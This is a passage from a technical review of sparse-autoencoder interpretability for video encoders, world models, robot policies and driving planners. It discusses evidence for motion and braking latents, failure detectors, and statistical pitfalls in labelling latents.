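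Dokme and Vishwanath first computed the similarities with the same encoder they trained the SAE on. VideoMAE's latents scored about 0.97 and DINOv2's between 0.32 and 0.37. When they used CLIP instead, all scores were between 0.67 and 0.68. An encoder that gives almost every clip a similar embedding would produce high scores even for meaningless latents, which may explain VideoMAE's 0.97. The original study mostly avoided this problem by scoring latents from CLIP and other models with DINOv2.

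Dokme and Vishwanath conclude from the CLIP scores that the two encoders' latents are equally monosemantic. But if two clips chosen at random also have a CLIP similarity of about 0.67, the scores would only show that the measure doesn't work here. Subtracting the average similarity of random pairs from the scores would show which explanation is right.

The score is also poorly suited to actions. A good latent for slowing should be active for a lorry in the rain, a taxi at night and a queue in bright sunshine. These clips look different, so the latent would get a low score, while a latent for rainy streets would get a high one.

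Action labels give a more direct test. For the top 50 latents of each SAE, Dokme and Vishwanath counted how many of a latent's eight most activating clips share the most common label. The lowest possible count is 1, and the average was 1.36 for the standard SAE, 1.60 for the temporal one and 1.74 for the raster one. The highest count for any of these latents was 4. These figures give little evidence that each latent represents one action, although the 174 labels are so finely divided that a latent for pushing could activate on clips with several different labels.

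### Telling motion from appearance

Several changes to a clip can show whether a latent depends on motion. Consider a clip of a car ahead that brakes, with its brake lights on throughout:

- *Frozen clip:* one frame repeats for the whole clip. A brake-light latent should stay active, while a latent for slowing should fall to zero.
- *Shuffled clip:* the frames are the same but their order is random. A latent that only needs the brake lights should hardly change.
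- *Reversed clip:* the car now appears to move backwards and speed up. A speed latent should have the same average as before, while a latent for slowing should change.

Researchers can use optical flow to test a latent on unaltered clips, by comparing scenes that look alike but differ in flow and checking whether the latent's activation changes with the flow. But in driving, flow depends on distance as well as speed, so a wall close to the car produces more flow than an open field does at the same speed.

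Shuffled and reversed clips are also unlike the encoder's usual input, so a latent may change only because the clip is strange. A less unusual clip could be made from a recording of a car moving at constant speed, by choosing frames with shrinking gaps, such as frames 0, 4, 7, 9 and 10. The car would then appear to slow down without its brake lights coming on.

Dokme and Vishwanath's main experiments include none of these altered clips. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) uses clips with controlled motion, but with linear probes and no SAE. It examines V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting the activations of hidden parts of a video, and VideoMAE-v2. The generated clips show a rolling ball whose speed, direction and acceleration vary while everything else stays the same, so the ball's appearance can't reveal its motion.

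Probes could read speed and the size of acceleration from the earliest layers. Direction became readable only about a third of the way through the network, where shuffled clips also became distinguishable from intact ones. This shows that the encoder represents frame order, but not that a particular latent depends on it. On a related task, telling physically possible events from impossible ones, the probes were most accurate in the middle layers and less accurate near the output. Dokme and Vishwanath's main results use the last layer, which may not be the best place to look for motion.

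The encoder also represented direction in a circular arrangement across dozens of dimensions, and Joseph and colleagues had to change many of those dimensions together to control it. An SAE might therefore split direction among many latents, each active for a narrow range of angles, rather than learn one latent for "moving left". Speed may be easier to find, although a ball on a plain background is much simpler than a street filmed from a moving car.

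### Which video models have dictionaries

*Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source toolkit for examining the internals of more than 75 image and video models and training SAEs on them. It supports two video encoders, ViViT and V-JEPA. The paper's conclusion mentions released SAEs for video transformers, but the list of released weights contains only dictionaries for the image models CLIP and DINO, trained on ImageNet photographs, so users may well have to train their own video dictionary. The paper's tests on CLIP suggest that $k = 64$ is low for images, because latents still responded to several unrelated things at $k = 64$ and $k = 128$.

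There appears to be no published SAE trained on V-JEPA or V-JEPA 2. *SparseJEPA* (2025) sounds similar, but it adds a sparsity penalty while training a JEPA model instead of interpreting one that is already trained.

*EraseSAE* (2026) places an SAE inside a text-to-video model and uses it to remove unwanted concepts. It replaces the usual one-vector-at-a-time encoder with a convolutional one that processes neighbouring positions together, on the grounds that flattening destroys spatial and temporal structure. One branch of the SAE holds the target concept, and the other holds the background, lighting and changes over time. This suits an object with a clear outline, but braking is itself a change over time, so the design might put it in the background branch.

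World models predict how a scene will change, often in response to an action. *Beyond Task Success* trained SAEs on robot models that combine such predictions with control, using separate dictionaries for activations about the present, the imagined future and the action. One of its measures, the Future Consistency Score, tests whether a latent's direction $d_j$ resembles later activations $\tilde{y}$:

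$$\text{FCS}_j = \underset{t\,:\,\text{latent } j \text{ active}}{\text{mean}}\;\; \max_{1 \le \delta \le H}\; \cos\big(d_j,\, \tilde{y}_{t+\delta}\big)$$

$H$ is the number of future steps considered. A high score may mean that the latent predicts future activations, but a latent that only describes the present can also score highly in a slow scene, where the next activations resemble the current one. Comparing the score with the latent's similarity to the current activation would reduce this problem.

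We know of no SAE study of a driving world model, though we could easily have missed one. Such a model would be a natural place to look for braking features, because researchers could give it the same camera image with two different actions and see which latents change.

### LpWM: which units are active, and how strongly

A model can also be sparse from the start, without an SAE. In *LpWM*, Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026) trained a world model whose own embeddings contain many exact zeros. An encoder turns each picture into an embedding $z_t$, and a predictor uses $z_t$ and the action to predict the next one, $\hat{z}_{t+1}$. Training minimises

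$$\lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\rVert_2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(z_{t+1})$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ pushes the embeddings towards a distribution with many zeros, and also stops the encoder from giving every picture the same embedding. In the planning experiments, about 30% to 65% of the units are active at once, far more than the 1% in Dokme and Vishwanath's SAEs.

The reason for using sparsity comes from an extreme case with one unit for each small region of possible states. Only the unit for the current region is active, so the effect of an action is simply to pass the activity from one unit to another, which a matrix can do. With $N$ regions on a $d$-dimensional grid, the one-step error is at most

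$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{2}\,(L+1)\,N^{-1/d}$$

where $L$ limits how quickly nearby states can move apart. Halving this bound takes 4 times as many regions in two dimensions but 64 times as many in six. LpWM therefore lets many units be active together. In a task where an agent pushes a T-shaped block, this raised planning success by up to 57 percentage points with predictors of medium complexity, but made little difference with the most powerful ones.

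Kuang and colleagues then tested what the active units represent. They simulated a dot moving through a room with several zones, each applying a different constant push. When they measured the overlap between the sets of active units at two positions, the sets were similar within a zone and changed sharply at its border. This held even when the zones were invisible, so the encoder couldn't have learned the borders from colour. A probe given only which units were active identified the zone with 94% to 99% accuracy, while the units' values gave a better estimate of the dot's exact position. The set of active units therefore indicates the regime (the rule of motion that currently applies), and their values describe the state within it.

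For a robot arm moving a cube, the regime should change when the gripper touches the cube. Kuang and colleagues measured how much the active set changed from frame to frame, and correlated this with three events:

| Event | Without temporal loss | With temporal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Arm movement | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Cube movement | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Gripper contact | 0.05 | 0.61 |

Sparsity alone made the active set follow the arm, which moves most of the time. The set followed the cube and the contact only when training also included a loss that penalises changes in the active set between neighbouring frames. In driving video, the set might similarly follow the passing scenery unless training discouraged it.

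If the idea carried over to driving, one set of units might mark "following a car" and their values might give the distance. However, LpWM's encoder processes one frame at a time, so its units could represent a short gap or brake lights but not slowing. The predictor has to infer speed by comparing several embeddings, which is why Kuang and colleagues give it three frames in the block-pushing task.

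## Evidence from robot policies

Like a driving planner, a robot policy turns camera images into motion and learns mostly by imitating recordings. But robots are easier to experiment on. Researchers can change a latent, let the robot arm move, feed the new camera image back to the policy, and see whether the arm still picks up a bowl. The teams that changed latents in SMTS and GTRS never had an altered planner drive on a road or in a simulator where other vehicles react.

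Most of this work uses two policies, OpenVLA and π0.5. OpenVLA is a language model that outputs each movement as seven tokens, each of which selects one of 256 possible values. In π0.5, a vision-language backbone processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller action expert produces a chunk (a short sequence of upcoming movements). Researchers usually run both in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket.

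### General and memorised latents

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained TopK SAEs on four layers of π0.5's backbone, four layers of its action expert and five layers of OpenVLA. At each time step, they averaged the activations of all tokens into one vector, so each latent has one value per time step. They then sorted the latents into general ones, which respond to the same kind of event, such as a grasp, in many scenes, and memorised ones, which are tied to a particular training demonstration or a few similar ones.

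To sort thousands of latents, they labelled 30 by hand for each dataset and fitted a classifier to four statistics. For LIBERO, the classifier is

$$P(\text{general}) = \sigma\big(-4.20 + 1.89\,o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,a - 0.36\,\ell\big)$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. Here $c$ is the share of episodes (attempts at a task) in which the latent is active. The other three are averages over those episodes: $o$ is how often the latent switches on, $a$ is its peak value, and $\ell$ is how long it stays on each time, as a share of the episode. The table covers π0.5's backbone and OpenVLA.

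| Policy and recordings | Latents | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal (10 tasks) | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |
| π0.5, LIBERO (40 tasks) | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID (1,545 tasks) | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |

DROID is a large collection of recordings from real robots in many places. Swann and colleagues conclude that larger and more varied training data lead to more general latents. That is plausible, but the DROID classifier has different coefficients, which could explain part of the difference. For example, a latent that switches on once in every episode, stays on for a tenth of it, and has an average peak of 1 would have a 0.49 probability of being general under the LIBERO classifier and 0.83 under the DROID classifier. With a cut-off of 0.5, the first would label it memorised and the second general.

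The example also suggests that the LIBERO classifier is too strict. A latent that marks the release of the object in every task with a single object could easily count as memorised. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that latents active only at the start or end of many episodes don't fit their two groups well.

Memorised latents can still be easy to interpret. Swann and colleagues could interpret 95 of 120 randomly chosen latents, although their classifier labels nearly all latents as memorised. DROID latent 322 is most active when the gripper grasps a chess piece in a particular office, and only weakly active for chess boards elsewhere. Someone who saw only its top frames might well name it "grasp", because every one of them shows a grasp.

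The driving counterpart would be a "braking" latent tied to one junction on one afternoon, the kind of memorisation that Motzkus and Bernhard worried about in their larger GTRS dictionaries. Timing can reveal such a latent. A general grasp latent switches on around the moment of the grasp, while a memorised one tends to stay on for most of the episode. Similarly, a memorised braking latent might be active long before the car begins to slow.

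Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, argue that policies also memorise positions. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task and copied them into the last two layers of the action expert while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the arm followed the movements of the first task. In a test with a real arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position, and the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials.

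Grant and colleagues conclude that the activations represent fixed coordinates rather than a concept such as "pick up the cup". But copying the last two of the action expert's 18 layers is close to copying the motor commands, which would send the arm to the old position whatever the earlier layers represent. The benchmark tests they cite are better evidence of memorised positions, because π0.5 succeeded in at most 38% of attempts after small changes to the objects' positions.

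### Averaging over tokens

On their project page, Swann and colleagues defend averaging by arguing that the time step is the natural unit for a robot. Grant and colleagues, whose study also first appeared in March 2026, tested what averaging removes. π0.5's action expert has 50 action tokens in each chunk. When the policy had to act on an SAE's reconstruction of the average of these tokens, success in LIBERO fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the SAE explained more than 95% of the variance.

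Averaging tokens can lose the order of actions. Suppose one token is (2, 0), for "move down", and the next is (0, 2), for "close the gripper". Their average is (1, 1) in either order, so no SAE trained on averages could distinguish moving down first from closing the gripper first. Merging the time steps of a path, as iPad does, could lose order in the same way.

In a later version of the study, Grant and colleagues compared five policies:

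| Policy | Success with one code per token | Success with one code for the average |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| SmolVLA | 67% | 66% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |

Averaging is therefore very harmful in two of the policies, makes little difference in two others, and helps in X-VLA. Some of the harm also comes from replacing the original vectors with the rebuilt ones, as they did in this comparison. When they kept the originals and added only a correction, the collapse disappeared in OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with continuous outputs. They don't list π0.5 among the policies for which this worked.

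They also tried a training loss like the one Dokme and Vishwanath used for video, which rewards similar codes at neighbouring moments. Similarity between neighbouring codes rose from 0.86 to 0.997, and success fell in every policy they tested. Codes this similar hardly distinguish approaching an object from grasping it. A braking latent from a driving SAE trained with such a loss might likewise be very smooth but miss the moment when braking begins.

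Averaging may also have contributed to the high share of memorised latents. In π0.5's backbone, most tokens are image patches, so the average mainly describes what the scene looks like. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues argue in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) that the finding depends on averaging and on naming latents by hand. They trained an SAE on each token separately and chose names from a fixed list, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". They accepted a name only if it was correct at least 90% of the time the latent was active in held-out episodes.

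On OpenVLA, the held-out episodes included a task that Ahmed and colleagues had not used for training or naming. Some latents kept their names in these episodes, while no individual neuron or random direction qualified for one. Two dictionaries trained from different starting points shared 81% to 83% of their named latents. These results show that OpenVLA has general latents, but they don't contradict the finding that most latents are memorised, because the naming rule only selects the latents that pass and doesn't classify the rest.

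### Changing a latent while the robot moves

Swann and colleagues tested two general latents from π0.5 in closed loop, each on three LIBERO tasks. From the tenth time step on, they added the latent's direction to every token's activation.

Latent 128 is normally active when the gripper is above an object, just before a grasp. When this latent was raised, the robot approached the object and hovered above it without picking it up. Latent 1902 is normally active while the robot carries an object to its destination. Raising it made the robot skip the grasp and move straight to the destination, and in one task the robot pushed the basket out of the way.

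Swann and colleagues describe these movements but don't give success rates. Hovering is weak evidence for the label of latent 128, because many disturbances could stop a robot from completing a grasp. Moving straight to the destination is harder to explain as general disruption. Swann and colleagues also warn that raising many latents with clear top examples had little or unpredictable effect. Similarly, the responses of SMTS latents to a red light poorly predicted their effects on braking.

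Ahmed and colleagues measured the effects on OpenVLA by holding one latent at a high value throughout an episode and counting how often the arm moved in the direction the latent was named after. For 12 of the 14 kinds of motion tested, the share of time steps with that motion rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Using random directions or other latents instead had little effect. This result is much stronger than descriptions of a few episodes because it includes a control and gives the size of the effect.

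In π0.5, however, raising the latent for arm movement in one direction lowered the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% for random latents. Ahmed and colleagues don't think the latent was mislabeled, because ordinary linear probes for the same movement also had a reversed effect. In SMTS, too, recorded correlations often predicted the wrong direction for a latent's effect on braking.

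An SAE isn't always necessary for such interventions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) projected a policy's internal activations onto its vocabulary. They found directions for how fast and which way the robot moves, and changing these directions affected its actions. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) used linear methods to read and control quantities related to actions. A simpler method may therefore be worth trying first when the quantity to control, such as speed, is already known.

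### Latents tied to events

A latent that is active during a grasp may also be active during the rest of the task. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, instead looked for latents that change at important moments. Their SAEs are ordinary ones with one code per token, and the new part is how they choose latents to test:

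1. They reduce the gripper's path to a few points, such that straight lines between the points stay close to the real path. These points, about four to seven per episode, often mark a grasp, a release or a change of direction.
2. Within each task, they group similar moments by camera image, robot state and progress through the task. They keep only groups that occur in at least half of the episodes.
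3. They score each latent by whether it spikes, switches on or switches off around these moments.

Suppose one latent stays at 5 throughout a task and another rises from 0 to 1 as the gripper closes. Ranking by average value puts the first latent higher, even though its constant value can't be used to tell when the grasp happens. The event score subtracts the average around the event, so it ranks the second latent higher.

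This changed the selection a great deal in OpenVLA, where only 5% of the latents with the highest event scores also had the highest average values. In π0.5 the overlap was 48%. Averaging only over moments near events made little difference by itself, because it selected almost the same latents as averaging over the whole task.

Jin and colleagues then set the selected latents to zero, one at a time, while the robot worked. The table shows the average change in success rate, in percentage points.

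| Part of the policy | Event score | Average near events | Average over task | Random latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | −19.2 | −4.2 | −4.5 | +0.7 |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | −2.7 | −2.2 | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | −96.4 | −96.2 | −96.4 | −8.1 |

Event scores clearly found more important latents in OpenVLA, where three of the five selected latents caused nearly all of the drop. The method had no such advantage in π0.5. The backbone hardly responded to any single latent, and the action expert failed almost completely with every ranking except the random one.

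If intervening on a latent reduces a robot's success, the robot depends on that latent, but the latent may not represent the event used to select it. In OpenVLA and in π0.5's action expert, intervening on latents selected for one task reduced success on other tasks nearly as much as on that task. Jin and colleagues suggest that these latents take part in computations that many tasks share.

Partial changes were more informative. When Jin and colleagues multiplied one action-expert latent by 1.5, the robot lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher and still succeeded in all 30 trials. Changing a different latent in another task added 7.2 cm, and the robot succeeded in all 20 trials. But the first latent came from the random sample, so finding it hadn't required the event scores. In a small study on a real robot, suppressing latents in the last layer of the action expert left the gripper farther from the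 coloured chips it had been told to approach, but Jin and colleagues could not reliably control which colour it approached.

Their interventions added only the change caused by the edit to the original activation, which kept the SAE's reconstruction error out of the policy. In OpenVLA, replacing the layer-31 activations with reconstructions, without changing any latent, cut success from 68.0% to 34.8%. At layer 16, success fell to zero, although the SAE explained 99.9% of the variance. Small errors can move OpenVLA's output from one of its 256 values to another, and the robot typically ended up standing still. The camera image then stopped changing, so the policy kept the robot still. An open-loop test would miss this failure because the recorded images keep changing whatever the policy outputs.

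For a car, researchers could find events from changes in speed and direction instead of the gripper's path. This should detect the start of braking but miss a red light that the planner ignores, because the car's motion wouldn't change. Jin and colleagues describe the same limitation for robots, where an object may slip without changing the gripper's path. Events based on the car's motion would therefore favour latents for current or planned slowing over latents for slowing that the situation calls for.

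### Detecting and explaining failures

If latents describe what a policy is doing, they might also show when it is about to fail. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, ran OpenVLA 500 times on ten LIBERO tasks and held out 95 runs for testing, 51 of which failed. They trained one failure detector on SAE latents and another on the original activations. They measured each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5.

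The latents scored 0.81 and the original activations 0.80. Rogers and colleagues also estimated a point of no return for each failure by restoring the simulator to earlier moments and letting the policy continue four times from each. Before this point, the latents scored 0.71 and the original activations 0.65. The 95% intervals overlap widely (0.62 to 0.79 and 0.57 to 0.74), and the comparison includes only 25 failures, so the latents' advantage may be due to chance.

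The detector may have partly learned which tasks are difficult. OpenVLA's success rate ranged from 12% on one task to 80% on another. Over all 500 runs, a detector given only the task would reach an AUROC of about 0.70, close to the scores before the point of no return. Comparing failures with successes on the same task would show how much the detector learns from the robot's behaviour.

The same problem affects individual latents. For latent 467, 29 of the 30 runs with the highest activity were failures, but all 30 came from the task that the robot fails 88% of the time, so 26 failures would be expected anyway. Latent 480 is more convincing because its top 30 runs also include 29 failures but cover four tasks. It is most active when the robot stays almost still near the object it should pick up. Rogers and colleagues treat such latents as markers of failure, not causes.

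Ahmed and colleagues tested their named latents on more policies, including LingBot-VLA, which, like π0.5, has an action expert. They used 30 tasks with 20 starting positions each for OpenVLA and 200 episodes for LingBot-VLA. The table gives AUROC.

| Policy | Tasks | Named latents | Original activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | LIBERO-Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenVLA | LIBERO-Object | 0.89 | 0.91 |
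| OpenVLA | LIBERO-Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| π0.5 | Four LIBERO tasks | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| LingBot-VLA | Lifting a pot | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| LingBot-VLA | Pressing a bell | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| π0.5, real robot | Placing a pot and lid on a stove | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| π0.5, real robot | Stacking cups | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Overall, the failure detector that uses the named latents performs about as well as the one that uses the original activations. On π0.5 in simulation, the detector using latents raised false alarms in 3% of successful episodes, compared with 6% for the other, and typically detected a failure after 10 time steps instead of 25. On the real robot, the intervals for both detectors include chance performance. The operator stopped failing attempts about two seconds after they went wrong, which left little data for either detector to use.

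As with the SMTS scoring adapter, the latents can't add information to the activations, so their advantage should be in explaining the alarm. If the latent for "gripper closing next" is active while the one for "gripper near bowl" is not, Ahmed and colleagues infer that the policy is about to close the gripper too early. When a car runs a red light, similar latents could help show whether the planner failed to represent the light or represented it and still planned to drive through.

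So far, the explanations are often wrong about the type of failure. A language model wrote them from the record of named latents, and it identified the correct type in 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, about as often as a simple rule applied to the same record. On the real robot's stove task, it was right in 3 of 8 cases. Its most common mistake there was confusing a lid the robot never grasped with one it grasped but didn't place, because the latents for holding the lid were briefly active even when the hand was empty.

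## How a convincing label can be wrong

On the stove task, latents named after holding the lid were sometimes active while the robot's hand was empty. Such errors are easy to miss when researchers judge a name by a latent's strongest examples. An invented driving latent shows how large they can be. Suppose a planner has processed 100,000 recorded frames, and the car brakes in 5,000 of them:

| | Braking | Not braking | Total |
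|---|---|---|---|
| Latent active | 2,400 | 1,600 | 4,000 |
| Latent at zero | 2,600 | 93,400 | 96,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of active frames that show braking, here 2,400/4,000 = 60%. Recall is the share of braking frames in which the latent is active, here 2,400/5,000 = 48%. An engineer who used this latent as a brake monitor would get a false alarm in two out of five active frames and miss more than half of all braking. Yet the 50 frames with the highest values might all show braking, because they make up only 1.25% of the active frames. (In SMTS, even a cluster that mixed slow, fast and turning scenes had a single route command in its top 50.)

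### How common braking is

A precision of 60% is still twelve times the base rate, which is the 5% of all frames that show braking. But precision changes with the base rate even if the latent behaves in exactly the same way. If $r$ is recall, $f$ is the share of non-braking frames that activate the latent (1,600/95,000 ≈ 1.7%) and $b$ is the base rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

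| Frames with braking | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1% | 22% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 20% | 88% |
| 50% | 97% |

The latent would seem almost perfect if tested on equal numbers of braking and non-braking clips, but on a quiet motorway, where braking is rare, most of its activations would be false positives.

Automatic tests of labels have a similar weakness. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a common test for language models, in which a judge reads a latent's description and predicts whether the latent is active in each of 100 texts, half of which activate it. If a judge applied the label "braking" without error to a set of frames, half of which activated the latent, it would be right for 60% of the active frames and 97% of the inactive ones. The label would score 79%, which makes the latent seem much better at detecting braking than it is.

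The counts in the first table could come from a latent that doesn't track braking. Suppose the car is approaching a junction in 6,000 of the frames and brakes in 3,600 of them. If a latent is active in 4,000 of these 6,000 frames, regardless of whether the car is braking, the car would be braking in about 2,400 of those 4,000. The latent's precision would be 60% and its recall 48%.

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) found a real case of this in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*. They trained monitors to predict when the final heading of a path planned by VAD would differ from the human driver's by more than 10°. A monitor that read VAD's internal planning vector had an AUROC of 0.910, but one given only the driving command already reached 0.795. Among strongly curved paths, where most of these failures occur, every monitor performed close to chance. The high overall scores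 came largely from telling turns apart from straight driving. A similar test for a braking latent would compare braking and non-braking frames among cars that approach similar junctions at similar speeds.

### 5,000 frames, 125 events

Braking lasts for many consecutive frames, so frames from the same event aren't independent. If each braking event lasts 40 frames (four seconds at ten frames per second), the 5,000 braking frames come from only 125 events. Treating every frame as independent gives a 95% interval for recall of 48% ± 1.4 percentage points. If the latent is active either throughout an event or not at all, it was active in 60 of the 125 events, and the interval widens to 48% ± 8.8 points.

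Most real cases lie somewhere between these extremes. With $n$ frames in events of $m$ frames each, and a correlation of $\rho$ between frames of the same event, the effective number of observations is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the 5,000 frames carry about as much information as 244 independent ones. Even this may be an overestimate, since several events can come from one drive with the same weather, driver and traffic.

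Repeated frames also make randomly chosen test sets unreliable. If a researcher sets aside a random 20% of frames for testing, the chance that all 40 frames of an event stay in the training set is $0.8^{40}$, or about 1 in 7,500. Nearly every test frame then has a near copy in the training data, and a latent that has memorised events looks as if it generalises. Splitting by driving log prevents this, but a latent can still respond to a particular place. If ten drives pass the same church just before a stop line, a "braking" latent may be responding to the church, and a test on an eleventh drive past it would not reveal the mistake. The test set should therefore contain new places as well as new drives.

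Advani and colleagues kept related frames together during training and computed intervals by resampling whole groups of frames. In one experiment, they added internal features to a monitor for LaneSegNet, a network that draws lane maps from camera images. The monitor's AUROC changed by −0.0135, with a 95% interval from −0.0347 to 0.0080. Resampling single frames would probably have given a much narrower interval, and the small drop might have looked like a real effect.

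### Searching until something matches

Researchers usually compare many latents with many possible labels. With 400 latents and five measures, such as speed, acceleration, curvature, braking and route command, there are 2,000 possible matches. If none were real, about 100 would still pass a test at the usual 5% level by chance.

Counting each frame as an independent sample can make a chance correlation look significant. With 100,000 independent frames, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.003, so a correlation of 0.05 would be 16 standard deviations from zero. But if the recordings contain 2,500 independent stretches of 40 frames, the standard deviation is 0.02 and the largest of 2,000 chance correlations would be around 0.07, so a correlation of 0.05 is unremarkable.

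The invented braking latent has a correlation of 0.52 with braking when each is counted as on or off, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the match. Corrections for multiple comparisons matter more for weak matches and for rare situations, where a label may depend on three or four events. They don't help distinguish a braking latent from a junction latent, because the junction latent really does correlate with braking.

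Selecting the latent that scores best can make it look better than it is. Suppose 20 latents each have a true recall of 40% on braking events. Measured on 125 events, each recall has a standard error of about 4.4 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 measured recalls will average about 48%, which is eight points too high purely because of selection.

The simplest remedy is to choose the latent on one set of logs, then measure the match once on a separate set. Choosing again after seeing the second result makes the test set part of the search, so it can no longer independently confirm the match.

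Shuffling the labels shows how strong the best chance match is likely to be. The researcher gives each drive the braking record of another drive, searches every latent and every measure for the best match, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The real match should be stronger than the best chance match in at least 95% of the shuffles. The researcher should move whole records, because shuffling single frames breaks up the 40-frame events and makes chance matches look weaker than they are.

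A researcher can also adjust the significance level for the number of comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by that number, so each of the 2,000 matches would need a p-value below 0.000025. This correction is strict when many latents respond to the same scenes. Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict because it limits the expected share of false matches among those reported, for instance to 5%.

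Searching for a latent that fits a few chosen pictures carries the same risk. Stevens and colleagues looked for a "Brazil" latent in a dictionary of about 24,000 latents for DINOv2 and found one that was active on Brazilian imagery. But the ImageNet pictures that activated it most strongly showed lamps. In this case, the top examples revealed that the label was wrong because the researchers had not used them to find the latent.

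### Dictionaries with random parts

A latent could also match its label well because almost any dictionary would contain a good match. To test this, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations of two language models while keeping parts of each SAE at or near their random starting values. One version fixed the dictionary directions and trained only the encoder. Another let each direction move only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point. A third fixed the encoder, so random weights largely determined which inputs activated each latent.

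The table shows results for a common SAE design, BatchTopK, on the model Gemma-2-2B. The SAE has 73,728 latents, with about 160 active at a time. One-latent probing measures how well the best single latent for a concept, such as a topic or a language, predicts that concept. Guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can change one of the model's answers without changing a related one, such as moving Paris to Japan while keeping French as the language spoken there.

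| Dictionary | Explained variance | One-latent probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions almost fixed | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The dictionary with almost fixed directions scored 0.88 on the test with a judge, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures can't confirm that an SAE has found meaningful features.

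The "almost fixed" directions are less random than that phrase suggests. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37°. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, nearly any target is almost perpendicular to a random start, and turning 37° towards it gives a cosine of 0.6 with that target. Training can therefore put a lot of learned information into these directions. The completely fixed versions are a cleaner test, and they do clearly worse on explained variance and causal editing. Across all models and designs, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three training runs per setting, the non-significant comparisons are weak evidence that the versions are equal. It is more worrying that the random versions score so high, particularly on probing.

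Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, almost all of them common ones. If driving activations behave similarly, an SAE has a fair chance of learning a separate latent for a common event like braking, but probably not for a rare one like a police officer directing traffic.

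Another control trains the SAE as usual, but on a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* and found latents about as interpretable as those from trained models. The ICLR 2026 version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits the claim to "many settings". In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one contributor summarised replies from interpretability researchers including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, who reportedly accepted the results but attributed part of them to the automatic labelling. The contributor was not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model.

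Training an SAE on an untrained copy of the network would be an especially useful control for SMTS, the planner that Gagvani and colleagues built, because the copy's query would still contain the car's history and the route command. The SAE could easily have latents for speed or left turns even though the network had never learned to drive.

Defenders of SAEs can also blame the evaluation methods. Korznikov and colleagues themselves describe their findings as a critique of those methods, not a verdict against SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests for language-model SAEs. He checked how much the scores vary when the tests are repeated on the same SAE, whether they agree with known features in artificial data, and whether they differ between stages of training. Two of the measures failed so badly that he advises against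 using them. Probing with a few latents was the most reliable, but even that did not separate variants of the same design well. A poor benchmark can hide progress as well as failure, so these results don't show that trained dictionaries are no better than random ones.

### Interpretability scores for images

There is less evidence for vision models. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP by eye and found clearer concepts for some trained latents in layers 3 and 9, but many ambiguous ones in layers 5 and 7. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, September 2026) reports a larger comparison, with 27 combinations of three image datasets, three encoders and three SAE designs.

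In a version of the judge test adapted to pictures, a captioning model describes each cell of a 4 × 4 grid. A language model reads the captions and activations for five strongly activating images and proposes a concept. It then predicts the activations in ten other images, half of them chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

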